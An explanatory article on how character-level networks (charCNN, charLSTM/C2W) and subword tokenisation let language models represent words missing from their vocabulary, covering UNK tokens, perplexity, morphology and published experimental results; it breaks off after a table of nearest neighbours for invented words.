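# Character-level models and subword tokenisation for unseen words: from charCNN and charLSTM to WordPiece

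## Words a language model has never seen

Character-level models and subword tokenisation are two ways to handle words that are missing from a language model's vocabulary. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. Speech recognition, machine translation and spelling correction use such models. For a long time, most of them worked from a fixed list of words and could not process or produce any word that was not on it.

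In the 2010s, researchers tried two ways to handle unseen words. Some kept the word as the unit and used a small network to compute its representation from its letters. Others replaced words with frequent pieces of text, called subwords, which a model can recombine into words that never occurred in its training text. The second approach prevailed, and the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes subwords as the normal unit of today's language models. Splitting a new word into known subwords lets a model process it, but doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it correctly.

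### One vector and one score per word

Words can be counted as tokens, which are occurrences, or as types, which are distinct forms. The sentence "the dog saw the cat" has five word tokens but four word types, because "the" occurs twice. A word-level language model needs every word type on its list at both the input and the output.

At the input, the model looks up each word in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, per word type. Each embedding consists of d numbers, which training adjusts until words with similar uses have similar vectors. For a vocabulary of |V| word types, the table contains |V| × d numbers. In *Finding Function in Form*, Ling, Luís and colleagues (2015) give the example of a language with 80,000 word types, for which the table contains 4 million numbers at d = 50.

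At the output the network turns the preceding words into one score for every word on the list, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

If the list had only three words, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Whatever the scores, the probabilities of the words on the list add up to 1, so a word outside the list gets none.

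### Why no word list is complete

A longer word list helps less than one might expect, because the number of types keeps growing as a text gets longer. Heaps' law describes this growth as |V| = kN^β, where |V| is the number of types, N is the number of tokens, and k and β are constants. Jurafsky and Martin cite values of β from 0.44 to 0.56 and sometimes higher. At β = 0.5, four times as much text yields twice as many types. Their own counts rise faster, from 38 thousand types in the one million words of the Brown corpus to 2 million types in the 440 million words of the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which implies an exponent of about 0.65. Ling and colleagues found about 20 million types in 60 million sentences of English Wikipedia, even after lowercasing. At d = 50, a table for all of them would hold a billion numbers, most of them for words that hardly ever occur.

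Such counts include many typing errors, numbers and foreign words, but they still grow when these are removed. In *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011) checked samples by hand and estimated that the English lexicon grew from 597,000 words in 1950 to 1,022,000 in 2000, about 8,500 new words a year. They also estimated that standard reference works omit 52% of this lexicon.

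Most words that a language model has never seen are rare. Under Zipf's law, the usual approximation, the second most frequent word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Corral and García del Muro (2020), in *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes*, started from 2.27 million types in about 2 billion tokens of English books. They dropped every type that occurred fewer than 10,000 times, along with Roman numerals and strings containing anything but the letters a to z. The remaining 11,042 types, under half a percent of the original number, still covered 93% of the tokens. Word lists probably lasted as long as they did because such a short list covers so much text. The other tokens are spread over millions of types, each with few occurrences to learn from. In the Brown corpus, about half of all types occur exactly once.

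The missing words also matter more than their share of the text suggests. *Learning to Create and Reuse Words in Open-Vocabulary Neural Language Modeling* (Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) points out that a document that has used a rare word once tends to use it again. A name missing from the model's vocabulary may well be what the document is about.

### What the unknown token loses

Word-level models usually represent unseen words with a placeholder, the unknown token, written UNK. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, describes the procedure. The builder fixes a word list, replaces every other word in the training text with UNK, and estimates the probability of UNK from its counts, as for any ordinary word. If the list contains every word in the training text, UNK never appears there and the model learns nothing about it. Ling and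 colleagues avoided this by replacing words that occurred only once with UNK half of the time, at random.

The words "aridification" (the process by which a region becomes dry) and "slenthem" (a musical instrument) are among those that Michel and colleagues found in books but not in dictionaries. A model with neither word in its vocabulary receives the sentence "The lecture on aridification came before the concert for slenthem" as "The lecture on UNK came before the concert for UNK." Swapping the two words would not change this input. The model can still infer something from neighbouring words, such as "concert for", but it loses the letters, which are evidence that the first word is related to "arid" and names a process.

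In their survey *Between words and characters*, Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) add two more problems with UNK. A system that writes text cannot give users a sentence containing UNK. And in languages where each word has many forms, rare words make up too much of the vocabulary for discarding them to be realistic.

An out-of-vocabulary (OOV) word is missing from the model's word list, an unseen word never occurred in the training text, and a rare word occurred there only a few times. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) describes a benchmark of nearly a billion words of text, with a vocabulary of 793,471 words and every word that occurred fewer than three times mapped to UNK. A word that occurred twice in the training text is therefore out-of-vocabulary and rare, but not unseen.

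The share of OOV words in a test text depends heavily on such choices. Chelba and colleagues report 0.28%, about one token in 360, but they drew up the list before setting the test text aside, which lowers the figure slightly. For WikiText-2, a much smaller collection of Wikipedia articles with 2.1 million training tokens, Kawakami and colleagues report 5.87%, or one token in 17.

### Perplexity, and how UNK distorts it

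The standard measure of a language model's predictions is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, and lower values are better. If a model gives the three words of a test text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and e to the power of 1.39 is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

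A single word with probability zero would make the perplexity infinite, so a word-level model needs UNK if its test text contains OOV words. But UNK can also lower perplexity without improving the model's predictions. Suppose the third word in the example is "slenthem", and a second model drops it from its vocabulary and gives UNK a probability of 1/2 in that position. Its perplexity falls to 2.5, although it predicts less about the text than the first model. A model whose vocabulary contained only UNK would score a perfect 1. *N-gram Language Models* therefore allows comparisons only between models with exactly the same vocabulary. The same caution applies to models that predict subwords or characters, because an average over short units measures something different from an average over whole words.

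### What words are made of

Most new words consist of morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning or grammatical function. For example, "cats" has two, "cat" and "-s". Linguists distinguish two main ways of combining morphemes, inflection and derivation. Inflection makes the grammatical forms of one word, such as "walk" and "walked", and its effect on meaning is usually predictable. Derivation makes a new word from another, such as "careful" from "care". Jurafsky and Martin note that both the choice of ending and the resulting meaning are harder to predict in derivation.

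A lookup table does not represent the parts that words share, because each word's vector is independent of the rest. Training may well capture that "cats" relates to "cat" as "dogs" does to "dog". But Vania and Lopez (2017) observe in *From Characters to Words to in Between* that this does not help with the much rarer pair "sloth" and "sloths". The table does not link the relationship to the final "s". Ling and colleagues make the same point with "Frenchification", which has no vector in the table even if the training text is full of "French" and other words ending in "-ification".

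How serious this problem is depends on the language. In agglutinative languages such as Turkish, words are chains of morphemes that each have one function and fairly clear boundaries. The Turkish verb form "okursam", roughly "if I read", divides into "oku" (read), "-r" (a tense marker), "-sa" (if) and "-m" (I). In fusional languages such as Russian, one ending has several functions and can't be divided further. In "stolom", a form of the word for "table", the ending "-om" marks the instrumental case and the singular, and shows the noun's declension. These are tendencies, and most languages mix them. English is fusional in "reads", where "-s" marks both the third person singular and the present tense.

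Russian and Turkish have many more word forms than English. In the training texts that Vania and Lopez used, English had 81,100 distinct word forms (types) in 1.2 million tokens, Russian had 103,500 in 0.8 million, and Turkish had 126,200 in 0.6 million. A Turkish word list therefore covers much less of the language than an English list of the same length, and a model has fewer occurrences of the typical entry to learn from.

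### Networks that read sequences

To use the regularities inside words, a model needs a component that turns a sequence of letters or word pieces into vectors. Three designs for this component are relevant to what follows.

A convolutional network slides small filters along the letters of a word. In "aridification", a filter of width three covers "ari", then "rid", then "idi", and gives a high value wherever the letters match the pattern it has learned. The network keeps only each filter's highest value in the word, and these values form the word's vector, sometimes after a further layer of processing. The vector therefore records that a pattern occurred but keeps little information about its position.

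An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory vector, so its output depends on the order of the items. At each step, learned gates control how much of the old memory stays, how much of the new item enters, and how much of the result is passed on. To represent a single word, researchers often run one LSTM forwards and another backwards over its letters and combine the two final states. An LSTM can also run over words and serve as the language model itself.

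A transformer, the design behind current large language models, processes all positions of its input in parallel. For each position it computes weights over the other positions, mixes their vectors according to those weights, and repeats this over many layers. It predicts the next item from earlier positions only. If a word enters a transformer as several pieces, the layers have to combine them.

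### Two remedies and three abilities

The first remedy keeps the word as the unit but computes its vector from its letters instead of looking it up in a table. The charCNN does this with convolutional filters and the charLSTM with an LSTM. The second remedy changes the units from words to frequent character strings, which include many whole words. Byte-pair encoding and WordPiece build a list of these strings and use single letters for anything the longer strings do not cover.

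Character-level models and subword tokenisation are both meant to handle unseen words, which can mean three different abilities. The most basic is representing the word at all, so that "aridification" and "slenthem" no longer share one unknown token. Both methods do this by design, except when a word contains characters outside the model's alphabet, because these systems often have an unknown token for characters too. Kawakami and colleagues, for example, replaced characters that occurred fewer than 25 times with a placeholder.

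Interpreting the word is harder, because its representation has to lead to correct predictions about meaning and grammar. Spelling is only sometimes good evidence for either. Ling and colleagues give the examples of "butter" and "batter", which look alike but are unrelated in meaning, and "rich" and "affluent", which are close in meaning but look different. A model could work out a good deal about "aridification" from its parts, but nothing in the letters of "slenthem" suggests a connection with music, so only the surrounding text can help.

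To produce unseen words, a model must reserve some probability for an unlimited number of sentences containing them, which Mielke and colleagues explain is impossible with a softmax over a fixed word list. The character-based networks that Vania and Lopez tested had this limit at the output: they accepted almost any word as input but could predict only the 5,000 most frequent words and UNK. Models that write letter by letter can produce words outside such a list, and Kawakami and colleagues note that they learn which strings look like English, such as "sustinated" but not "bzoxqir". However, a string that looks like English may still be the wrong word. A sentence about yesterday needs the past tense of a new verb, and a model can write any number of plausible strings without producing that form.

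## The charCNN: a language model that reads words through character filters

In *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2016) replaced the table of word embeddings at the input of a language model with a charCNN. The rest of their model works with whole words. An LSTM reads the word vectors in order, and a softmax predicts the next word from a fixed list.

Botha and Blunsom (2014), in *Compositional Morphology for Word Representations and Language Modelling*, had already built word vectors from morphemes, but this requires a separate program to cut every word into morphemes. The charCNN needs no such program because it learns from the text which strings of letters help to predict the next word.

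### From letters to features

The model starts with a table of character embeddings, each a vector of d = 15 numbers. Kim and colleagues tuned the model on the standard version of the Penn Treebank, an English collection that contains 51 different characters, so the table holds only 765 numbers. The model adds a start mark and an end mark to every word, written ^ and $ here. A word of l letters becomes a grid C with d rows and l + 2 columns, one column per character or mark.

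A filter H is a smaller grid with d rows and w columns, where w is its width. It slides along the word one character at a time. At each position i, the network multiplies every number in the filter by the number it covers, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias) and applies the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

f[i] = tanh(⟨C[*, i : i+w−1], H⟩ + b)

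The angle brackets stand for multiplying and adding, and C[*, i : i+w−1] for the w columns that start at position i. The network then keeps only the highest value in the word, a step called max-over-time pooling, where "time" means position:

y = max_i f[i]

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that character embeddings have only two numbers each:

| | ^ | c | a | t | s | l | o | h | $ |
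|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second number | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

The filter has width 2, columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a bias of −1. In "cats", the last position covers "s$". The sum there is 1×1 + 0×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 − 1 = 1, and tanh(1) is 0.76. The other positions, "^c", "ca", "at" and "ts", give −0.76, 0, −0.96 and −0.46. The feature for "cats" is the largest of these five values, 0.76.

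For "sloths" the highest value is again 0.76, from the same "s$", while the "sl" at the beginning gives only 0.46. That 0.46 is also the highest value in "sloth", which has no "s" at the end. The filter thus gives "cats" and "sloths" a common feature that separates "sloths" from "sloth", even if "sloths" never occurred in the training text. However, "bus" would also score at least 0.76, so a single filter can't distinguish a plural from a singular that ends in "s".

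Because the model takes the maximum, a strong match counts fully however long the word is. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) gives a similar reason for taking a maximum over whole sentences: most words don't influence the label of a given word, so averaging over all of them makes little sense. The maximum discards positions, so only the start and end marks tie a pattern to a place in the word.

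The larger of Kim and colleagues' two models has 1,100 filters: 50 of width 1, 100 of width 2, 150 of width 3, and 200 of each width from 4 to 7. The smaller has 525, with widths from 1 to 6. The values of all the filters together form the word's vector y.

### The highway layer

Each number in y reports on one short string. Even the widest filter covers only seven characters, fewer than the nine letters of "-ification", and a word like "misinformed" has evidence at both ends. Something has to combine the features. An ordinary network layer would compute a completely new vector from y, but Kim and colleagues used a highway layer, which can also pass features on unchanged:

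t = σ(W_T y + b_T)

z = t ⊙ ReLU(W_H y + b_H) + (1 − t) ⊙ y

Here W_T and W_H are tables of learned weights, b_T and b_H are learned biases, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector t is the transform gate, which sets how much of each new value enters the output z. The carry gate, 1 − t, sets how much of the old value stays. If a feature's old value is 0.76 and its new value is 2, a gate of 0.9 gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.76 ≈ 1.88, while a gate of 0.12 gives about 0.91, much closer to the old value.

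Highway layers come from *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), which used them to train networks of up to 100 layers that were otherwise hard to train. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a negative starting value for b_T, so that the layer mostly copies its input at first. Kim and colleagues started it near −2, which gives a gate value of about 0.12. Their model had only one or two highway layers, so depth was not much of a problem. They suggest that the layer suits a charCNN because it can combine some of the local features and pass the others through unchanged.

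### From word vectors to the next word

The output of the last highway layer takes the place of the word embedding. For the k-th word of the text, call it x_k. The LSTM combines it with its previous output h_{k−1} and its memory c_{k−1}:

i_k = σ(W_i x_k + U_i h_{k−1} + b_i)

f_k = σ(W_f x_k + U_f h_{k−1} + b_f)

o_k = σ(W_o x_k + U_o h_{k−1} + b_o)

g_k = tanh(W_g x_k + U_g h_{k−1} + b_g)

c_k = f_k ⊙ c_{k−1} + i_k ⊙ g_k

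h_k = o_k ⊙ tanh(c_k)

The three gates are f_k for the old memory, i_k for the new content g_k, and o_k for the output. Kim and colleagues stacked two such layers. Each word j on the list still has its own learned vector p_j and bias q_j, and the final h_k gives it the score h_k · p_j + q_j for the softmax.

Training adjusts all these parts together, without any labels for suffixes. When the model has read "absurdity" and assigns too low a probability to the next word, "is", the correction passes back through the LSTM and the highway layers to the filters and the character embeddings.

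Going by the published layer sizes, the character embeddings and filters in the large English model have about 78,000 parameters, while the input table of the matching word-level model has 6.5 million. But the charCNN model's two highway layers add about 4.8 million, and its first LSTM layer is larger because its input is longer. The totals are therefore almost equal, at 19 million for the charCNN model and 20 million for the word-level model. The saving is large only when the vocabulary is large. For Arabic, with 86,000 word types, the charCNN model has 69 million parameters and the word-level model has 121 million. Most of those 69 million are in the output vectors p_j, which the charCNN does not replace.

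### English: a gain that depends on the highway layers

The Penn Treebank has about one million training tokens and a list of 10,000 words. Kim and colleagues trained the following models on it, among others:

| Input to the LSTM | Perplexity, small model | Perplexity, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings from a table | 97.6 | 85.4 |
| charCNN, no highway layer | 100.3 | 84.6 |
| charCNN, one highway layer | 92.3 | 79.7 |
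| charCNN, two highway layers | 90.1 | 78.9 |
| charCNN, one ordinary layer | 111.2 | 92.6 |

The large charCNN with two highway layers lowered perplexity from 85.4 to 78.9. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) reports a similar perplexity, 78.4, for a word-level model with 1,500 LSTM units per layer, compared with 650 in the charCNN. Kim and colleagues estimate that the word-level model has 52 million parameters.

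The filters alone account for little of this gain. Without a highway layer, the large charCNN improves on the word table by less than a point, and the small one does worse. *Character-Word LSTM Language Models* (2017) points out that the small charCNN did worse even though its LSTM layers had 300 units and the word model's had only 200. Replacing the highway layer with an ordinary layer made the results much worse, so extra parameters do not explain the improvement, although Kim and colleagues allow that the ordinary layer may have been hard to train. Highway layers also brought no gain to models that used only word embeddings. The improvement seems to come from combining the filters with the highway layer's gates.

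The charCNN's lead over word-level models is less secure than the table suggests. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* also reports a perplexity of 82.7 for a word-level model of about 20 million parameters, which would reduce the lead from 6.5 points to 3.8. At the small size, the lead disappears with a better baseline. *Syllable-aware Neural Language Models* (Assylbekov, Myrzakhmetov and colleagues, 2017) shortened the word vectors to 108 numbers and used the saved parameters for a larger LSTM. This word-level model reached 88.0 with 5 million parameters, against 92.3 for the small charCNN. For English, then, the charCNN result shows that a model can do without a word table at the input, but it is only weak evidence that the model is better without one. An improved word-level LSTM with 24 million parameters has since surpassed all these figures, with a perplexity of 51.1 on the same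 text (listed in *Noisin*, 2018).

Adding the word table back did not help Kim and colleagues either. A large model that used both word embeddings and the charCNN scored 81, slightly worse than the charCNN alone. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) found that combining embeddings with spelling information did help transformers that work with subwords. They averaged each subword's embedding with a vector computed from its first 16 bytes, which improved the models about as much as 8% more computation would have. With the spelling vector alone, their largest model did about as well as with ordinary embeddings, which agrees with the earlier finding that models can do without an input table.

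### Six other languages

English has few word forms, so Kim and colleagues considered their results for other languages the more important ones. They kept the design and settings from English and compared three kinds of input: word embeddings, the sum of a word embedding and the embeddings of the word's morphemes, and the charCNN. The texts had about one million tokens, or four million for Arabic. These are the perplexities of the large models:

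| Language | Word types | Word input | Morpheme input | charCNN | Change from word to charCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 46,000 | 493 | 398 | 371 | −25% |
| German | 37,000 | 286 | 263 | 239 | −16% |
| Spanish | 27,000 | 200 | 177 | 165 | −18% |
| French | 25,000 | 222 | 196 | 184 | −17% |
| Russian | 62,000 | 357 | 271 | 261 | −27% |
| Arabic | 86,000 | 172 | 148 | 148 | −14% |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because each language has its own text and word list. In every language in the table, the charCNN beat the word table by more than the 8% it gained on English, with the widest margins in Russian and Czech. The morpheme model achieved most of that improvement too. The charCNN beat it by 4% to 9% in five languages and matched it in Arabic.

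On larger texts of 17 to 57 million tokens, Kim and colleagues could train only the small models, because their GPUs had just 2 gigabytes of memory. The charCNN again beat the word table in every language, by 6% in French and up to 18% in Czech. But in Russian its perplexity was 313, while the morpheme model of Botha and Blunsom reached 300, the only time in these experiments that a morpheme model did better. Botha and Blunsom's model is of an older and generally weaker type than an LSTM, but it uses morphemes at the output as well as the input. The large Russian text has 497,000 word types in 25 million tokens, or about 50 tokens per type, so a model that learns a separate output vector for each type has few examples of most types. That may be why sharing morphemes at the output helped here, though Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

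### More text, smaller gain

If the charCNN helps because rare words have poor vectors in a table, its advantage should shrink as the training text grows and each word occurs more often. Kim and colleagues tested this on German by training small models with different amounts of text and different vocabulary sizes. The charCNN lowered perplexity by 16% to 21% with one million training tokens, depending on the vocabulary size, and by 8% to 10% with 25 million.

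The gain was also larger with a longer list. At five million tokens, it was 8% with 10,000 words and 21% with 100,000, which include many more rare words. Both patterns fit the explanation. Still, the charCNN did better in every combination, and even at 25 million tokens there was no sign of the gain disappearing.

Assylbekov and colleagues compared the charCNN with a model that builds word vectors from syllables, and sorted the test words by their frequency in training. The charCNN's advantage was larger for frequent words than for rare ones. The researchers' explanation is that the filters can learn more about a word the more often it appears in training, while the syllable model cannot use anything smaller than a syllable. A charCNN is therefore useful for more than rare words, since with enough examples it can also learn facts about a particular frequent word.

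### What the network learned

To see which words the network treats as similar, Kim and colleagues compared word vectors by the angle between them and listed the closest ones. They did this for the large English model, both before and after the highway layers:

| Word | Nearest before the highway layers | Nearest after the highway layers |
|---|---|---|
| while | chile, whole, meanwhile, white | meanwhile, whole, though, nevertheless |
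| you | your, young, four, youth | we, your, doug, i |
| richard | hard, rich, richer, richter | eduard, gerard, edward, carl |
| his | this, hhs, is, has | hhs, this, their, your |
| misinformed | informed, performed, transformed, inform | informed, performed, outperformed, transformed |
| looooook | look, cook, looks, shook | look, looks, looked, looking |

Before the highway layers, the nearest neighbours are words with similar spelling. After them, "you" is next to "we", and "richard" is next to other first names. Nothing in the letters of "you" points to "we", so the network must have learned this from the contexts in which "you" occurs. With its two marks, "you" is only five characters long, so a single filter can respond to the whole word. The charCNN can therefore imitate a lookup table for short, frequent words, though imperfectly. For "his", the highway layers move "hhs", presumably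 the abbreviation of the US Department of Health and Human Services, from second-nearest neighbour to nearest. Kim and colleagues call this a clear mistake, possibly due to the small amount of text.

The last two words in the table were not on the word list, so the network had no such training on them. "Looooook" ends up next to "look" because max-over-time pooling keeps only each filter's highest value, and repeating a letter changes that value little. The two words contain the same single characters and the same pairs of neighbouring characters, so every filter of width 1 or 2 gives them identical values. Among strings of three characters, the only difference is "ooo".

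"Misinformed" is a harder test, and the result is mixed. All its neighbours after the highway layers end in "-formed", and Kim and colleagues note that the network places unlisted words near words of the same part of speech, which is useful for predicting the next word. But "performed" and "transformed" are unrelated in meaning to "misinformed", and "informed" is nearly its opposite. The network has learned the word's grammar from its ending, but little of how "mis-" changes the meaning. The published list has only three unlisted words (the third is "computer-aided", whose nearest neighbour is "computer-guided"), so it illustrates how the network handles such words but doesn't measure how well.

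Kim and colleagues had expected each filter to respond to a particular morpheme, but the strings that gave each filter its highest value were generally not morphemes. When they fed short strings to the charCNN, however, those from the beginnings of words, those from the ends and those with hyphens formed separate groups. In *Language Modeling for Morphologically Rich Languages*, Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2018) trained the same design on more languages and found filters that are easier to interpret. For example, one Turkish filter of width 6 responded to many forms of "üniversite" (university).

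Examining one filter at a time may also be the wrong approach, because the later layers use all the filters together. In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) measured how much each group of letters in a word contributed to the network's decision. Their network resembled the small charCNN without a highway layer, and they trained it to label the grammatical features of single Finnish, Spanish and Swedish words. For most words, the letters that contributed most matched the segment that linguists had marked by hand. Among unbroken strings of letters, the marked segment ranked in the top two in 76% to 93% of cases.

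Their Spanish results also show how such a network can deal with the problem of "bus". A final "-a" often marks the feminine, as in "gratuita" (free), but "gusta" (likes) is a verb and has no gender. In "gusta", the final "-a" counted in favour of "feminine", the stem "gust" counted against it, and the network correctly chose "no gender". But it wrongly labelled as feminine 44 of the 243 words that end in "-a" without being feminine. Godin and colleagues also trained the network on grammatical labels, which favours learning morphemes more strongly than training only to predict the next word.

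### What the perplexities leave out

None of the perplexities above measures how well a charCNN handles unseen words. In the Penn Treebank text that Kim and colleagues used, UNK had already replaced every word outside the 10,000-word list, in both the training and test text. In the other languages, UNK replaced the words that occurred only once. The charCNN could have used the original spellings, but Kim and colleagues kept to the prepared texts so that their figures would be comparable with earlier ones. "Misinformed" therefore appears in their list of neighbours but did not affect the scores. The scores do support the claim that the charCNN gives better vectors to words that appear in its training text, including rare ones.

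Replacing words with UNK can hide much of a language. In *On the Relation between Linguistic Typology and (Limitations of) Multilingual Language Modeling*, Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2018) show a ten-word Finnish sentence about the Greeks, geometry and ancient Egypt in which every word except "jossa sitä" ("where it") becomes UNK when the vocabulary is limited to the 10,000 most frequent words. They also note that a Finnish model's perplexity rises from about 20 with a 5,000-word vocabulary to about 2,000 when the vocabulary includes every word in the training text.

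Gerz and colleagues therefore kept all training words when they compared the charCNN with the word table in 50 languages, using 40,000 training sentences for each. *Language Modeling for Morphologically Rich Languages* reports that the charCNN did better in all 50. Perplexity fell from 494 to 371 in English, from 2,267 to 1,350 in Turkish and from 4,263 to 2,236 in Finnish. In Chinese, where words are only a few characters long, it fell only from 826 to 797. These results are much stronger evidence for rare words, because the word lists included even words that occurred only once in training. But words that appeared only in the test text still shared one random vector in every model, including the charCNN, so this study did not test how well the charCNN reads unseen words either.

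The charCNN model can read "misinformed" but can't predict it, because its output is still limited to a fixed word list. This doesn't matter for some uses, such as representing text for other tasks, which is the main use of the transformer BERT. *CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) replaced BERT's subword vocabulary with a charCNN and improved results on a range of medical tasks, where a general vocabulary cuts many technical terms into unhelpful pieces. A model that writes text needs a different output. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes one that still builds a vector for each word from its characters, but with a transformer instead of Kim and colleagues' filters, and then uses another transformer to write the next word character by character. However, *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) found that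 models with such a word-level stage, which compresses each word into one vector, are worse at manipulating individual characters than models without one.

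## The charLSTM: building a word vector letter by letter

A charCNN records which strings of letters a word contains but keeps little information about their order. C2W (character to word), which Ling and colleagues published in 2015, uses an LSTM to process the letters in order. Like the charCNN, it turns a spelling into a vector and can replace the word table at the input of any network.

### Regular endings, arbitrary stems

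Because the vectors in a word table are independent, what a model learns about "French" and "-ification" cannot help it with "Frenchification". Building vectors from letters solves this problem but creates another, because similar spelling is poor evidence of similar meaning. Endings such as "-ing" and "-ly" have fairly regular effects, but "lesson" and "lessen" are unrelated in meaning, as are "butter" and "batter". In *Meaning to Form*, Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) measured the link between sound and meaning in words that consist of a single morpheme. They trained one LSTM to predict the sounds of these words, and another that also received a vector for each word's meaning. In English, adding the meaning vector reduced uncertainty about the sounds by only about 3%, or 2.5% after they controlled for word class. The shared information is the same in both directions, so the sounds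 provide equally little information about the meaning.

C2W has to learn both general rules about endings and individual facts, such as that "rich" belongs near "affluent". Ling and colleagues chose an LSTM because its gates let the effect of a letter depend on all the letters before it, so changing a single letter can produce a very different vector.

### Reading a word in both directions

C2W first looks up a vector of 50 numbers for each character. For "cats", a forward LSTM reads "c", "a", "t" and "s", updating its memory at each step much as the word-level LSTM does after each word. Its final state, s^f, depends on the whole word. A backward LSTM with its own weights reads "s", "t", "a" and "c" and ends in the state s^b. The word's vector combines the two:

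e_w = D^f s^f + D^b s^b + b_d

D^f and D^b are learned weight matrices, and b_d is a learned bias. In the main version, each final state has 150 numbers and the word vector has 50.

A memory of one number is enough to show why letter order matters. Suppose each step halves the old memory and adds the value of the new letter, with d = 1, o = 2 and g = 3. For "dog", the memory goes from 1 to 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5 and then to 0.5 × 2.5 + 3 = 4.25. For "god", it goes from 3 to 3.5 to 2.75. Adding the letter values without halving the memory would give 6 for both words.

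In this example, the last letter has full weight and the first has a quarter of that. A real LSTM recomputes its gates at every letter and can retain information from early ones, but its state still tends to depend more on recent input. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition*, therefore expected the forward LSTM's final state to represent the suffix best and the backward LSTM's final state to represent the prefix best.

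### Size and speed

The English word table in Ling and colleagues' experiments has 4.3 million parameters, 50 for each of about 86,000 word types. C2W has 50 parameters for each of the 618 characters in the English text, or 30,900. Ling and colleagues estimate that the rest of the model has roughly 150,000, for a total of about 180,000.

The figure of 150,000 looks too low. In the paper's description, the two LSTMs have eight weight matrices of 150 × (50 + 2 × 150) numbers, a total of 420,000, and combining the final states takes another 15,000. Even so, C2W would have only about a ninth as many parameters as the word table. It also grows only when new characters appear, while the table grows with every new word. Neither count includes the output softmax, which both models need.

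Running two LSTMs over every word takes longer than looking up a vector. After training, however, a given spelling always produces the same vector, so a program can store the vectors of frequent words and run the LSTMs only for rare ones. Storing all of them would recreate the word table. During training the weights keep changing, so the program can reuse a vector only within one batch of sentences.

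In language modelling, C2W and the word table both processed about 300 words per second during training, because the softmax took most of the time. In a task without a large softmax, C2W processed 2,000 words per second and the word table processed 6,000.

### Five languages and two tasks

For language modelling, Ling and colleagues trained on one million words of Wikipedia text in each of five languages and used 20,000 more for development and testing. An LSTM read the word vectors and predicted the next word from the 5,000 most frequent words plus UNK. The second task was part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. For this they used separate, hand-labelled texts and a bidirectional LSTM over the words.

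| Language | Perplexity, word table | Perplexity, C2W | Tagging accuracy, word table | Tagging accuracy, C2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.38 | 57.39 | 96.97% | 97.36% |
| Portuguese | 46.17 | 40.92 | 95.67% | 97.47% |
| Catalan | 35.34 | 34.92 | 98.09% | 98.92% |
| German | 43.02 | 41.94 | 97.51% | 98.08% |
| Turkish | 44.01 | 32.88 | 83.43% | 91.59% |

C2W did better in every comparison. Perplexity fell by 25% in Turkish, where a suffix can turn "evde" (in the house) into "evden" (from the house), but by only 3% in English and 1% in Catalan.

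These results are better evidence about unseen words than Kim and colleagues' first charCNN experiments, in which UNK had already replaced the rarest words in the text. C2W received every word in its original spelling, while the word table used its UNK vector for unseen words. But the perplexities do not separate unseen words from rare ones. They also include the prediction of UNK, which must often be the correct answer in Turkish with only 5,000 words on the list. Some of the Turkish gain may come from predicting more accurately that the next word is unlisted, without predicting which word it is.

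Ling and colleagues reasoned that a model which learned only regular prefixes and suffixes would do worse than a word table, because it would miss everything peculiar to individual words. On English, C2W did slightly better than the word table, so it must have learned many such peculiarities too.

Vania and Lopez later rebuilt both models and confirmed that the charLSTM beats the word table. They could not reproduce the exact perplexities, even after a detailed discussion with Ling. Their perplexities were lower for English and higher for Turkish, which they suspected was due to differences in text preparation and the randomness of training. We can therefore be more confident that the charLSTM beats the word table than we can be about the size of its gain on Turkish.

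C2W raised tagging accuracy in Turkish from 83.4% to 91.6%, roughly halving the error rate. It also beat the Stanford tagger, a standard program with hand-designed features, which reached 87.3%. In English, the two were nearly equal. Ling and colleagues acknowledged that a morphological analyser might have achieved similar results in Turkish, but they wanted to show that a network can learn from data what experts had designed by hand.

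A word's spelling doesn't always show its class. Nothing in the letters of "snake" marks it as a noun, so if the word is missing from the labelled text, the tagger has to rely on the rest of the sentence. A table of word vectors trained on a large unlabelled text can help, because it may place "snake" near "cat" and "dog". Adding such a table to C2W and slightly changing how it computes its output raised English accuracy from 97.36% to 97.78%.

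### "Noahshire" and "phding"

To see what C2W does with new words, Ling and colleagues made up two and listed the five known words with the most similar vectors:

| Word | Nearest known words |
|---|---|
| John | Richard, George, James, Robert, Edward |
| Noahshire (invented) | Nottinghamshire, Bucharest, Saxony, Johannesburg, Gloucestershire |
| phding (invented) | mixing, modelling, styling, blaming, christening |

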